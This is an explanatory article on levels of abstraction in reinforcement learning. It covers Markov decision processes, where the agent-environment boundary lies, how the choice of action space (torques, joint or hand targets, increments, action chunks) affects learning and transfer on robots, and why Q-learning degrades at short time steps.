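# Levels of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning: Actions and States from Motor Commands to High-Level Situations

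## The same robot described at different levels

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make decisions that earn a high total numerical reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play chess and Atari games or control robots. Before learning starts, a designer has to choose what counts as one decision. For a robot, one decision can be setting a motor's voltage for the next thousandth of a second or choosing which room to enter next. The designer also chooses what information the program has for each decision, which can be raw sensor readings or just the name of a room. Together these choices determine the level of abstraction at which the program learns.

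A wheeled robot has to carry a parcel across an office building, a trip of about two minutes. Reinforcement learning divides this situation into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything the agent acts on. At each time step the agent receives the state of the environment and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state, and the cycle repeats. The robot might receive +1 on delivery, −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions, and learning means changing the policy to get more reward.

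### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by six items:

- a set S of states
- a set A of actions
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s
- a reward function R
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1
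- a probability for each possible starting state

The agent tries to maximise the expected value of the discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts. As Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent becomes more far-sighted as γ approaches one. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy, and the Q-value of a state and an action is the expected return if the agent takes that action first and then follows the policy. Q* denotes the Q-values under the best policy. An agent that has Q* can find the best action in any state by choosing the one with the highest Q*, without a map or look-ahead.

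A state is "Markov" if it and the current action predict the next state and reward as well as the full history would. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), treats this as a requirement on what the designer puts into the state, not as a limit on which problems qualify. If the parcel robot found a door locked a minute ago and that still matters, the state has to include it.

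### Where the agent ends and the environment begins

The textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows many kinds of states and actions. Actions may be the voltages applied to the motors of a robot arm, or decisions such as whether to have lunch or go to graduate school. States may be direct sensor readings or symbolic descriptions of the objects in a room. Time steps can be equal intervals of real time or successive stages of a decision.

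Sutton and Barto's examples use quite different levels of abstraction. A pick-and-place arm sets motor voltages and reads joint angles and velocities, because fast and smooth movement requires direct control with little delay. A bioreactor agent sets target temperatures and stirring rates, and separate control systems run the heaters and motors to reach those targets. An office robot that collects empty cans has only two states, high battery and low battery, and chooses between searching, waiting for someone to bring a can, and going back to recharge. Other components handle navigation and control the arm.

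The agent is usually smaller than the robot, because Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. The motors, linkages and sensing hardware are therefore outside the agent. So is the computation of the reward, even though it may run on the same computer. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. Someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it. One robot can also contain several agents, each with its own boundary, and a high-level agent's decisions then form part of the state that a lower-level agent faces.

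Sutton and Barto pose the question of where to draw the line between agent and environment in an exercise about driving. The driver's actions could be the use of the pedals and steering wheel, the torques on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to drive. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these, and they describe the choice of representation in general as "more art than science". Theory has made little progress on the question since. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) links the difficulty of studying the boundary in general to the field's lack of a standard mathematical model of an agent, although it has one of an environment, the MDP.

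For the parcel robot the candidates look like this.

| Action | Matching observation | What other parts of the robot must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage on each wheel motor | Encoder counts (how far each wheel has turned), motor current | Nothing above the electronics |
| Torque on each wheel | Encoder counts, wheel speeds | The voltage that gives this torque |
| Speed of each wheel | Camera images, current speed | The torque for this load and floor |
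| Waypoint, a spot on the floor ahead | Position on a map, nearby obstacles | Steering and speed |
| "Go to room B" | Room label | The path and the way round people |
| "Deliver the parcel" | Destination, parcel on board or not | Everything |

If the voltage agent acts 1,000 times per second, it makes 120,000 decisions in the two-minute trip. A wheel-speed agent that acts ten times per second makes 1,200. An agent that only chooses the next room makes about four. An agent whose only command is "deliver the parcel" makes one decision and has nothing left to learn about the trip.

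These counts matter because the main reward arrives at the end, and the agent has to find out which of its decisions led to it. Barto calls this the credit-assignment problem. Discounting makes it harder. With γ = 0.99 per decision, a reward that follows the fourth decision keeps 97% of its weight at the start. A reward that follows the 1,200th keeps about six millionths, and after 120,000 decisions the weight is too small for a computer's usual number format. To keep the 97%, the voltage agent would need a γ of about 0.99999975. The discount factor therefore means little without knowing how long a decision lasts. The coarse agent has less data to learn from, since a trip gives it only four recorded decisions. The wheel-speed agent gets 1,200, though many of those will be nearly identical.

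### Three separate choices

"High-level" can refer to what a command specifies, how long it lasts, or which differences between states the agent's input preserves. These often change together, as they do down the rows of the table, but they can vary independently. The robot could hold a wheel speed for a millisecond or for ten seconds. A policy that outputs room names could update its choice ten times per second, using full camera images as input.

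The term "temporal abstraction" has different meanings in different papers. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) uses it for courses of action that last for many time steps. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the difference between a command that gives a target directly and one that gives a change from the current position. The 2026 paper also uses "spatial abstraction" for the boundary between the learned policy and the hardware controller, which is a matter of what a command specifies.

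Three common devices stretch a decision over time:

- An action repeat holds one command for a fixed number of steps.
- An action chunk is a short sequence of future commands that the policy outputs at once.
- An option is a high-level action defined by the states where it may start, the policy it follows, and the rule for when it ends.

An option such as "go to room B" can react while it runs because its policy reads the state at every step. If a person steps into the corridor, the policy can steer the robot round them. If the robot is instead executing a chunk of twenty wheel speeds, the remaining speeds go to the motors unchanged unless the designer has built in a way to cut the chunk short.

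A state abstraction maps several detailed states to one, which determines what information the agent's input preserves. The label "corridor" covers thousands of positions and any number of camera images. It also applies whether the far door is open or locked, and if that difference affects the trip, the label alone does not have the Markov property.

### What moving up a level does

Put a controller between the agent and the motors. The agent issues a command u, for instance a wheel speed, and the controller turns it into a primitive action a, the finest action in the description, here a voltage. Write κ(a | s, u) for the probability that the controller picks a in state s under command u. The agent cannot change the controller, so by Sutton and Barto's rule the controller is now part of the environment, and the agent faces new transition probabilities:

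T′(s′ | s, u) = Σₐ κ(a | s, u) · T(s′ | s, a)

The physics in T is the same as before, but the learner has a different problem to solve. At the level of voltages, the robot's next speed depends on the weight of the parcel and on the floor. At the level of wheel speeds, a good controller compensates for most of these effects, so the next speed is close to the one the agent commanded. If the controller has a memory, such as a running total of past errors, that memory becomes part of the environment's state, and an agent that cannot observe it may face a problem that is no longer Markov.

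When a command runs over many steps, the transition function describes the state in which the command ends, and the command's reward is the discounted sum of the rewards received while it runs. The result is a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP), a decision problem whose actions can take different amounts of time.

Any policy over commands also determines which primitive actions the robot takes in each situation. Sutton and colleagues call this lower-level policy the flat policy. But many patterns of voltage correspond to no sequence of commands. If the "go to room B" routine always drives down the middle of the corridor, no choice of rooms will make the robot hug the wall, even when a trolley blocks the middle. With the same rewards and discounting in real time, the best return at the upper level can therefore equal the best return at the lower level but never exceed it. Abel warns that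 replacing primitive actions with options may leave an agent with no near-optimal policy to find. In principle, the designer can avoid this loss by keeping the primitive actions alongside the options, but the agent then has more choices to search through at every step and may learn more slowly.

A higher-level description greatly reduces the number of policies to search. If the building's floor is divided into 1,000 squares and the robot can move in four directions from each, there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ policies that assign one move to each square, a number with 603 digits. If the squares are grouped into five rooms in a row, with two commands in each, forward and back, there are 2⁵ = 32 policies, and a learner could try all of them in an afternoon. Whether any of the 32 is good depends entirely on the routines that carry out "forward" and "back".

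That reduction changed the states and the actions together. In *On the necessity of abstraction*, Konidaris (2019) points out that a compact problem for a particular task needs abstract versions of both, because the transition function is defined over both sets. His example is chess. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, received the board as an eight-by-eight array and chose among legal moves, whereas a robot at a real chessboard has video images and joint motors. Three photographs of the same position, taken from different angles and with differently styled pieces, are three different inputs for the robot but a single input for AlphaZero. According to Konidaris, AlphaZero's designers had already supplied a good deal of human knowledge by formulating the problem that way.

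### Values depend on the line

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that where one draws the line between agent and environment can matter, even though the robot does the same thing wherever the line is. In Atari games, for example, a program commonly shrinks the screen image before the learner receives it. One can count the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent. The program runs identically either way, but Q* is generally different.

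Jiang's smallest example can be restated with a door. The parcel robot's only action is to push the door, which earns a reward of 1 if it opens and 0 if it is locked. The door is locked half the time. A small light on the lock shows whether the door is locked, but it is no longer visible once the image is shrunk. The learner can only predict 0.5, whatever the input. If the state is the shrunken image, Q* is 0.5 and the learner is exactly right. If the state is the full image, Q* is 1 when the light shows the door is unlocked and 0 when it shows the door is locked, so the learner is always off by 0.5.

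The difference also affects theoretical guarantees, even though the robot and the door are the same. A standard lower bound on the learned policy's return is v* − 2√(C(ε + ε′)). Here v* is the best possible return, C reflects how well the data cover the available actions, ε is the error that remains after fitting to limited data, and ε′ is the mean squared gap between Q* and the nearest function the learner can represent. Suppose C = 1 and ε = 0. With the shrunken image as the state, ε′ is 0 and the bound is 0.5, which is the return the robot actually gets. With the full image, ε′ is 0.25 and the bound falls to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which guarantees nothing because rewards are never negative.

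The engineer is right about the rest. Jiang notes that the expected return of a fixed policy from the usual starting conditions does not depend on the boundary between agent and environment, and that many learning algorithms behave identically wherever it is drawn, as long as they can represent the same functions. His examples concern how observations are processed, but the same distinction applies to motor commands. Counting a fixed wheel-speed controller as part of the agent does not change what the robot does, but letting the learner set the voltages itself makes new policies possible.

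Simulators make it easy to accidentally include information in the state that a real robot could not have. If a program saves the simulator's whole memory as the state, including its random number generator, every transition becomes deterministic. Q* then gives the values for an agent that can foresee when each simulated person will step into the corridor, and no robot with a camera can match those values.

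Jiang proves with a constructed case that demonstrations from such an all-seeing expert can even be worthless. In a parcel-delivery version of that case, the delivery ends at two lockers, one of which is open, and the robot can phone ahead to make it more likely that locker A is the open one. The expert can tell which locker is open, so it always picks correctly and has no reason to phone. The robot can't tell, so it should phone and then try locker A, but the expert's demonstrations may never include a call, no matter how many there are.

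## What the motor controller does beneath the learned policy

Suppose the parcel robot also has an arm for lifting parcels onto a shelf. Each joint of the arm has a motor that produces torque, a turning force measured in newton-metres (Nm). A policy can output the torques directly. It can also output a target angle or speed for each joint, or a target position for the hand, and a controller below the policy then computes the torques many times per second.

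Torque commands give the policy the most freedom but also require it to learn the most. An untrained policy usually outputs numbers close to zero. If those numbers are offsets from a resting pose, the arm stays close to that pose, but if they are torques, the arm drops, and the policy first has to learn to hold it up. A torque policy also has to learn to counteract the forces that a moving joint exerts on the others, which an engineer could have calculated from the arm's masses and lengths.

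### From a target to a torque

The usual controller for target angles acts like a spring with a damper:

torque = Kp × (target angle − current angle) − Kv × current speed

Kp, the stiffness, is the torque in newton-metres that the controller applies per radian of error. Kv, the damping, is the torque in newton-metres that it subtracts per radian per second of velocity. Engineers call these gains and often tune them by hand.

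Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Torque Control for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, used Kp = 20 and Kv = 0.5 for a position-controlled Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors. If one knee is at 0.8 radians, has a target of 1.0 radians, and is turning towards it at 1 radian per second, the torque is 20 × (1.0 − 0.8) − 0.5 × 1 = 3.5 Nm.

Suppose a stone stops the knee 0.5 radians short of its target. The torque rises to 10 Nm and stays there until the policy moves the target. With Kp = 80, the stiffest setting in the simulations of Chen and colleagues, the formula gives 40 Nm, which is more than the 33 Nm they treat as safe for the robot's joints. The policy chooses only the target angle, so the gain determines how hard the leg pushes against the stone. Under position control, the gains largely determine how "compliant" a robot is, meaning how readily it gives way on contact.

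Lowering Kp makes a joint softer but less accurate. If the robot's weight puts 4 Nm on a joint with Kp = 20, the joint settles 0.2 radians (11 degrees) away from its target, where the spring term balances the load. A policy can learn to compensate by setting the target beyond the angle it needs. At very low Kp, the target is a poor predictor of the joint's position, and the policy is in effect choosing torques.

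The simplest controller for target speeds has one gain:

torque = Kv × (target speed − current speed)

With Kv = 5, a target of 2 radians per second and a current speed of 1, the torque is 5 Nm. If an obstacle stops the joint, the torque rises to 10 Nm and stays there while the joint is blocked, because the formula doesn't include position. Some velocity controllers also keep a running position target computed from the commanded speeds, so the torque on a blocked joint can keep rising.

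A policy can also output a change in angle, and the torque then depends on whether the controller adds that change to the measured angle or to the previous target. Suppose the knee with Kp = 20 is again blocked by the stone, and the policy outputs +0.05 radians at every step. If the controller adds each change to the measured angle, the target stays 0.05 radians ahead and the torque stays at 1 Nm. If it adds each change to the previous target, the target is 0.5 radians ahead after ten steps and the torque is 10 Nm.

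### Hand positions and inverse kinematics

For many tasks, it is natural for the policy to command the hand's position. A camera can show where the shelf is, and the reward probably depends on whether the parcel gets there. But the arm has no motor that moves the hand directly, so the controller has to convert hand positions into joint angles.

Calculating the hand's position and orientation (its "pose") from the joint angles is easy and has exactly one answer. Calculating the joint angles from the pose is called inverse kinematics. It can have several answers, since the arm may be able to reach the same pose with the elbow up or down. An arm with seven joints usually has infinitely many. If the target is out of reach, there are none.

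Even where answers exist, a small movement of the hand can require a very fast movement of a joint. Take an arm with two 0.4-metre links whose elbow is bent by an angle θ away from straight. The distance from shoulder to hand is 0.8 × cos(θ/2) metres. To move the hand outward at 0.1 metres per second, the elbow must straighten at 0.1 / (0.4 × sin(θ/2)) radians per second. That is 0.35 radians per second when the elbow is bent by 90 degrees, but 14, or more than two full turns per second, when it is bent by 2 degrees. When the arm is straight, no elbow speed will move the hand outward. This pose is called a singular position. Arms with more joints also have singular positions well inside their reach, for instance where two joint axes line up.

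In general, the hand's velocity equals J × (joint velocities), where the Jacobian matrix J depends on the current joint angles. The controller has to invert J, and near a singular position the inverse contains enormous numbers. In *A Comparison of Action Spaces for Learning Manipulation Tasks*, Varin, Grossman and Kuindersma (2019) use a common remedy, replacing the inverse with Jᵀ(JJᵀ + αI)⁻¹, where α is one millionth. For a single joint and direction, this changes 1/j into j/(j² + α), which never exceeds 500. Near the singular position, the hand then falls short of the commanded velocity instead of a joint having to spin at an impossible speed.

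Inverse kinematics also relies on an accurate description of the arm. *Implicit Kinematic Policies* (Ganapathi, Florence and colleagues, 2022) points out that a fixed error in a joint's angle sensor, common on cheap or cable-driven robots, becomes a large and non-linear error in the hand's position. A one-degree error at the shoulder shifts the hand by 1.4 centimetres when a 0.8-metre arm is fully extended, and by different amounts and in different directions when the arm is bent. In joint space the error stays at one degree, which is easier for a network to learn to correct.

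### Early comparisons in simulation

The first comparisons favoured more structure below the policy. Peng and van de Panne (2017) trained simulated two-dimensional figures to walk, and target angles and velocities gave faster learning and more robust movement than torques, according to *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (Azimi, Farrahi and colleagues, 2026). Chen and colleagues object that the 2017 study compared torques and joint positions at the same decision rate, although torque policies need a higher one, and that the study's own torque results improved as the rate increased.

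Varin and colleagues compared four action spaces on a simulated seven-joint arm that hammered a nail, inserted a peg with 2 millimetres of clearance, and pushed a block without tipping it over. The action spaces were torques, target joint positions and velocities, the same joint targets with a controller that uses the arm's masses to compute the torques, and task-space impedance control, in which the hand behaves as if a spring and damper connected it to its target. Policies using impedance control learned fastest on all three tasks with both learning algorithms tested. For peg insertion with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, they needed 140,000 steps, compared with 460,000 for torques and 610,000 for plain joint targets. The researchers' explanation is that the peg fits at a small, simple set of hand poses, but the matching set of joint angles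 is complicated, so a joint-space policy has to learn inverse kinematics as part of the task.

Varin and colleagues gave the torque policy considerable help in these experiments. They switched gravity off for two of the tasks and cancelled it with extra torques in the third, because the torque policy learned none of them with gravity on. They worked in simulation, where the controllers' model of the arm is always accurate, and left open how the controllers would perform if it were wrong. Martín-Martín and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion for following paths, opening doors and wiping surfaces, also only in simulation. According to Azimi and colleagues' summary of that work, hand commands with impedance control did well across the tasks on learning speed, energy use and safety.

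### From a simulated arm to a real one

The ranking changed when researchers ran the trained policies on hardware. In *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023) trained over 250 agents to reach for a point or push a wooden box with the Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint research arm. They compared 13 kinds of command. For each kind, they trained five policies per task in simulation and ran the best three on the real arm. The table gives average success rates, in percent, for some of these kinds of command.

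| Command | Reaching, simulated | Reaching, real | Pushing, simulated | Pushing, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 100 | 100 | 97 | 90 |
| Joint position, as increment from current angle | 100 | 86 | 99 | 48 |
| Joint position, absolute | 100 | 6 | 87 | 4 |
| Hand velocity | 100 | 43 | 99 | 73 |
| Hand position, absolute | 99 | 25 | 100 | 57 |
| Torque | 100 | 64 | 40 | not run |

Hand velocity was the best command during training, but joint velocity worked better for both tasks on the real arm. Joint velocity also needed the least tuning. Policies that commanded absolute joint positions lost nearly everything they had learned when they were moved to the real arm.

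Aljalbout and colleagues attribute much of this to tracking error, the gap between the position the policy commands and the one the arm reaches a step later. A policy that outputs absolute angles can move the target across the joint's whole range in a single step, and the simulated and real arms move toward such a distant target differently. The real arm also has safety software that limits sudden changes, and the absolute-position policies had learned movements in simulation that exceeded the arm's motion limits at every step. Adding the same limiter to the simulator made learning much worse. They suspect that the limiter violated the Markov property.

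The torque policies for pushing were too jerky to run near a rigid table without risking damage to the arm. Penalties for rough movement and a higher decision rate did not fix this. In reaching, replaying the real robot's commands in the simulator gave the largest mismatch for torque control, with an average joint error of 0.52 radians, compared with 0.03 for joint velocity control. Torque control has no feedback loop below the policy, so any difference in friction or mass between the simulator and the robot directly changes the movement.

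### Torque commands on legged robots

Results on legged robots are different. Chen and colleagues trained a torque policy for the A1 that acts 200 times per second and compared it with a position policy that acts 50 times per second, above a controller that runs 200 times per second. The torque policy learned slowly at first but ended with a higher return than position policies with any of three stiffness settings. On the real robot, the torque policy did not fall over during three downward kicks, even though the third pushed the robot's body to the floor. The position policy, with the softer Kp of 20, fell over after the second. The kicks were not identical, and Chen and colleagues think that training with such kicks would have made the position policy more robust. They expected torque policies to be harder to transfer from simulation but found no extra difficulty.

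The evidence for better transfer comes from *Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots* (Kim, Berseth and colleagues, 2023), which used TOCABI, a two-legged humanoid 1.8 metres tall and weighing 100 kilograms. With the position policy, the feet hit the ground with about 1,800 newtons on the real robot but less than 1,400 in simulation, and the robot stamped as it walked. With the torque policy, the forces were very similar in both. When the robot stepped on an unexpected obstacle (in simulation, a box one centimetre high), it lost its balance with the position policy but kept walking with the torque policy.

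As in the example of the knee and the stone, the foot lands early, the joint stops short of its target, and the controller pushes harder against the ground. A torque policy does not do this automatically.

A position controller does not have to be stiff. Kim and colleagues tested their position policy over the box at 25 walking speeds, retraining it each time they halved the stiffness. At an eighth of the standard gain, 15 of the 25 runs finished without a fall, and successive halvings raised this number to 18, 22, 22 and finally 25. The torque policy never fell either. Low stiffness therefore seems to matter more here than the absence of a controller, and the remaining advantage of torque is that nobody has to search for the right gain. With position control, squatting and walking worked at a quarter or an eighth of the standard gain, running needed half, and gains that suited TOCABI made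 the simulation of Atlas, a humanoid of similar size, unstable. The torque policy needed no such changes.

In a broader simulated test, Kim and colleagues varied masses, friction, delay, leg length and other properties after training. The torque policy stayed upright in 74% of 4,870 cases and the position policy in 71%, a much smaller difference than the obstacle test suggests. The position policy was more robust to errors in mass and motor strength.

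Pretraining can partly remedy the torque policy's slow early learning. Kim and colleagues calculated the torques that hold the robot up in many poses, collected 200,000 examples over five hours, and trained the policy on them for less than ten minutes before reinforcement learning began. The torque policy could then stand from the start, and it learned at least as fast as the position policy.

Nobody has explained why torque commands work on legs and fail on arms. Decision rate is probably not the reason, because TOCABI walked with a policy that chose torques only 62.5 times per second, about the rate Aljalbout and colleagues used for arms. But Kim and colleagues gave the TOCABI policy a recorded walking motion to imitate, which the arm policies lacked, and penalised large contact forces and sudden torque changes.

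### Four commands for a camera-guided arm

The arm studies discussed so far gave the policy exact object positions. In June 2026 Azimi and colleagues reported a test that instead used a camera on the wrist of a Panda arm. The policy received a 64-by-64-pixel colour image, the joint angles and speeds, the hand's height and its own previous action, and it issued a command every 40 milliseconds. It had to lift a red block to a height of 17 centimetres or push the block as far as possible across a white base.

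The study compared four command types: joint velocities, joint-position increments, hand-pose increments and hand-pose velocities. Both kinds of hand command went through the same inverse kinematics solver. All increments started from the arm's measured position. Training used PPO in simulation, with ten independent runs per command type and varied lighting, textures, camera positions and gains.

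In simulation, all four command types lifted the block in 98 to 100% of attempts, and hand-pose increments were the fastest. On the real arm, 12 picking trials and 10 pushing trials per command type gave these results. All figures except the number of lifts are medians.

| Command | Lifts out of 12 | Time per pick | Jerk, picking (m/s³) | Push distance | Collisions, pushing | Jerk, pushing (m/s³) |
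|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint velocity | 12 (100%) | 3.6 s | 16 | 40.5 cm | 8 | 14 |
| Joint-position increment | 12 (100%) | 2.1 s | 53 | 10.4 cm | 0 | 24 |
| Hand-pose increment | 5 (42%) | 14.8 s | 27 | 5.0 cm | 0 | 60 |
| Hand-pose velocity | 0 (0%) | – | 25 | 0 cm | 2.5 | 25 |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a low value means smooth movement. A hand-written picking program also succeeded in all 12 attempts, with even less jerk (11), but took a median of 16 seconds per pick.

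The hand-pose increment policy often dragged the block towards the robot's base before lifting it. Its five successes came only after the researchers limited how close the hand could get to the base. The hand-pose velocity policy drifted into unstable positions or left the permitted area.

Azimi and colleagues blame inverse kinematics. If the lengths of the real arm's links differ slightly from the simulated ones, the solver computes the wrong joint targets. Near singular positions, its targets can also require abrupt joint movements, which the simulated motors carry out but the real ones, with friction and delay, do not. The velocity version probably made this worse because it divides the difference between the solver's joint angles and the current ones by the 0.04-second cycle, so an error of 0.01 radians in the solver's answer changes the commanded joint speed by 0.25 radians per second.

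The paper gives two reasons for the smoothness of joint velocity. The first is that a jump in a position target changes the torque by Kp times the jump, a jump in a velocity target changes it by Kv times the jump, and Kp was larger than Kv at every joint. This comparison is not quite fair, because the two gains have different units. Over a cycle of 0.04 seconds, a change of 1 radian per second corresponds to only 0.04 radians of movement, so the position controller reacts more strongly only if Kp is more than 25 times Kv. The paper does not give the values of the gains. The second reason, which is more convincing, is that joint positions add up the commanded velocities over time, so rapid ups and downs in the commands partly cancel.

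Joint velocity produced the smoothest movement when pushing, with the lowest jerk, but it had a median of eight collisions, mostly because the hand pressed forcefully on the block's edges. Both increment types had a median of zero. The paper attributes their softer contact to the position controller, whose stiffness had been reduced to stop the real arm from vibrating.

The study used one robot, one block and two tasks. Twelve successes in twelve trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 80%, so the picking results don't show which of the two joint commands is better, although the gap between joint and hand commands is too large to be luck. For picking, the researchers took the two policies with the highest simulated return, tried both on the real arm and reported the better one, so the real-arm results provide little evidence of how much training runs vary. They also rescaled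 the commands for the real arm, reducing joint velocities to a fifth of their simulated size but slightly increasing joint increments in picking. They did not compare absolute joint positions, and they dropped torque after it proved hard to train and unstable in simulation.

### Increments, absolute targets and errors within a chunk

Feng and colleagues ran the largest comparison on real arms, published in February 2026, with over 13,000 real trials of more than 500 trained models. They used imitation learning, in which a policy learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations, without reward or trial and error. The tasks were touching a cube, picking up a cup, placing the cup on a plate, and passing a cube from one arm to a bowl held by the other, plus ten tasks in simulation.

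All the policies sent their output to a position controller, so the study does not test velocity control. It compares absolute targets with increments, and joint space with task space. The scores below are averages over the robots and the simulator. A score of 100 means complete success, and partial progress on the real-robot tasks earns partial credit.

| Learning method | Hand, absolute | Hand, increment | Joint, absolute | Joint, increment |
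|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (predicts one action) | 63.4 | 78.4 | 71.2 | 79.7 |
| Flow matching (can represent several good actions) | 71.9 | 82.9 | 79.6 | 88.0 |

Incremental targets scored 8 to 15 points higher than absolute ones, though individual tasks had exceptions. In the two-arm task with flow matching, absolute joint targets scored 74.7 and incremental ones 74.6. Feng and colleagues think increments are easier to learn because the network only has to judge which way to move from the current position, while for an absolute target it must work out coordinates for the whole workspace from an image.

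Reinforcement learning results give this some support. *VIRAL* (Xue, Ben and colleagues, 2025) trained a simulated humanoid to walk between tables, put down one object and pick up another. The robot solved the task reliably when its policy output increments, but not when it output absolute joint targets. Aljalbout and colleagues also found that increments transferred better than absolute joint positions, although they made little difference for joint velocities.

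The advantage of increments depends on where each one starts. The policies of Feng and colleagues output action chunks, and a chunk of increments can mean two things. In a step-wise chunk, each increment builds on the target before it. In a chunk-wise one, every increment starts from the robot's position at the beginning of the chunk. If s is that position and z₁, z₂, … are the policy's outputs, the target at step i is

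- step-wise: s + z₁ + z₂ + … + zᵢ
- chunk-wise: s + zᵢ

Suppose every output in a 50-step chunk is 1 millimetre too large. With chunk-wise actions, every target is off by 1 millimetre, but with step-wise actions the errors add up and the last target is off by 50 millimetres.

Feng and colleagues get a general bound by treating the 50 prediction errors as one vector and the 50 target errors as another. Step-wise decoding multiplies the prediction-error vector by a matrix with ones on and below the diagonal. For a chunk of k steps, this matrix can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most 1 / (2 sin(π/(4k + 2))), which is about (2k + 1)/π. For k = 50, the maximum is about 32. Chunk-wise decoding multiplies by the identity matrix, so the factor is always 1.

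The factor of 32 is a worst case that requires errors to mostly point the same way. If the errors are independent and average zero, the typical factor is about 5. The bound also assumes that prediction errors are the same size in both schemes, but chunk-wise outputs grow as the arm moves away from its starting point, and larger displacements may be harder to predict. On the real arm, chunk-wise increments scored roughly 10 points higher on average. None of this applies to a policy that observes the robot before every increment, since each increment then starts from a fresh measurement. The best chunk length between observations was shorter for increments than for absolute targets.

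### Why the studies disagree about hand commands

Policies with task-space actions learned fastest in simulations by Varin and colleagues but failed on the real arm used by Azimi and colleagues. Such policies did well on the real arms used by Feng and colleagues, where hand increments with flow matching averaged 91% on the single-arm tasks.

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Varin and colleagues counted learning steps. In reinforcement learning the policy begins with random actions, and random movements of the hand are more likely to hit a nail or a box than random movements of seven joints. Aljalbout and colleagues saw the same advantage in simulated pushing, but on the real arm their hand-velocity policies lost more of their success than the joint-velocity ones. In imitation learning the demonstrations already show where the nail is, so this exploration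 advantage disappears.

Transfer from simulation matters at least as much. A hand command depends on a model of the arm, which the simulated arm matches perfectly and a real arm does not. Feng and colleagues both trained and tested on real arms, so their policies did not have to transfer from simulation. Their good scores are evidence that inverse kinematics does not make hand commands unworkable on hardware. The failures of Azimi and colleagues probably required both the inverse kinematics solver and the mismatch between the model and the real arm.

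"Task space" also covers different controllers. Varin and colleagues computed torques that make the hand act like a spring, using the arm's exact masses. Aljalbout and colleagues converted hand velocities into joint velocities with a routine that also pulls the joints back towards a default pose, and succeeded in 73% of real pushes. Azimi and colleagues solved for joint angles, derived speeds from them, and had no successful picks. Because the tasks and observations also differed, the results don't show how much of that gap comes from the controller.

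Within a single study, whether hand or joint commands work better can depend on the amount of data. Using regression, Feng and colleagues got 76% with hand increments and 70% with joint increments from 100 demonstrations per task, and 90% and 91% from 500. They argue that a joint-space policy has to learn the arm's geometry from the data, which takes more examples and a more capable model but avoids the solver's errors. Hand commands had the advantage again when they trained one policy for two different arms, or adapted a large model already trained on other robots. Moving the hand ten centimetres to the left means the same thing on any arm, but the effect of turning the third joint by ten degrees depends on the arm's geometry.

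The choice between hand and joint commands can also depend on the task. Ganapathi and colleagues note that hand commands have tended to suit tabletop work and joint commands whole-body movements. For example, a policy that lifts a box with the robot's elbows needs to control where the elbows are, but a hand target leaves that to the solver. Their own design avoids the choice by scoring each candidate action both as joint angles and as the resulting positions of every link. In simulation, it matched or beat standard policies that used the best single action space for each task.

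## How long each command lasts

The parcel robot's wheel-speed policy makes ten decisions per second. If its designer raises the rate to 1,000 and changes nothing else, the best possible policy cannot get worse, because the robot can still repeat each command 100 times. Yet many learning algorithms do worse at the higher rate, because each decision has less effect, the discount factor covers less time, and random movements cancel out.

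### Short steps make actions look alike

The robot is in a corridor, 20 metres from the room where it has to deliver the parcel. It drives at 1 metre per second, either towards the room or away from it. Delivery earns a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per second, so driving straight there is worth 0.99²⁰ = 0.818. If the robot first drives the wrong way for one time step of δ seconds, it arrives 2δ seconds late, and the Q-value of that mistake is 0.99^(20 + 2δ).

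The mistake lowers the Q-value by 0.016 when steps last one second, by 0.0016 when they last a tenth of a second, and by 0.000016 when they last a thousandth. The values along the corridor run from 0.818 to 1 at every step length, and the learner has to fit that whole range. An error of 0.001 in its Q-values is harmless with one-second steps, but with steps of a thousandth of a second it is about 60 times the difference between the right direction and the wrong one.

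Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, described this problem for Q-learning, which learns Q-values from experience and picks the action with the highest one. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, proved it for a broad class of problems. In a step of length δ, an action can earn only a reward proportional to δ and move the state only a distance proportional to δ. If values change smoothly from state to state, then

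Q(s, a) = V(s) + δ · A(s, a)

where V is the value of the state and A, the advantage, settles to a fixed number as δ shrinks. In the corridor, A is about −0.016 per second for the wrong direction. In the limit Q equals V for every action, and the Q-values no longer contain any information about which action is best. The exception is a place where values jump. At the top of a staircase, even a very short step can cost a lot.

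Baird's remedy, advantage updating, learns V and A separately, so A never has to be recovered from a tiny difference between large numbers. He tested it on a simple control problem where the agent moves a number towards zero and is penalized for both distance and speed. The table shows how many steps each method needed to learn the correct policy to within 0.001.

| Time step | Q-learning | Advantage updating |
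|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 | 196 |
| 0.1 | 239 | 214 |
| 0.01 | 1,003 | 216 |
| 0.0001 | 96,764 | 216 |
| 0.000001 | 10,524,463 | 216 |

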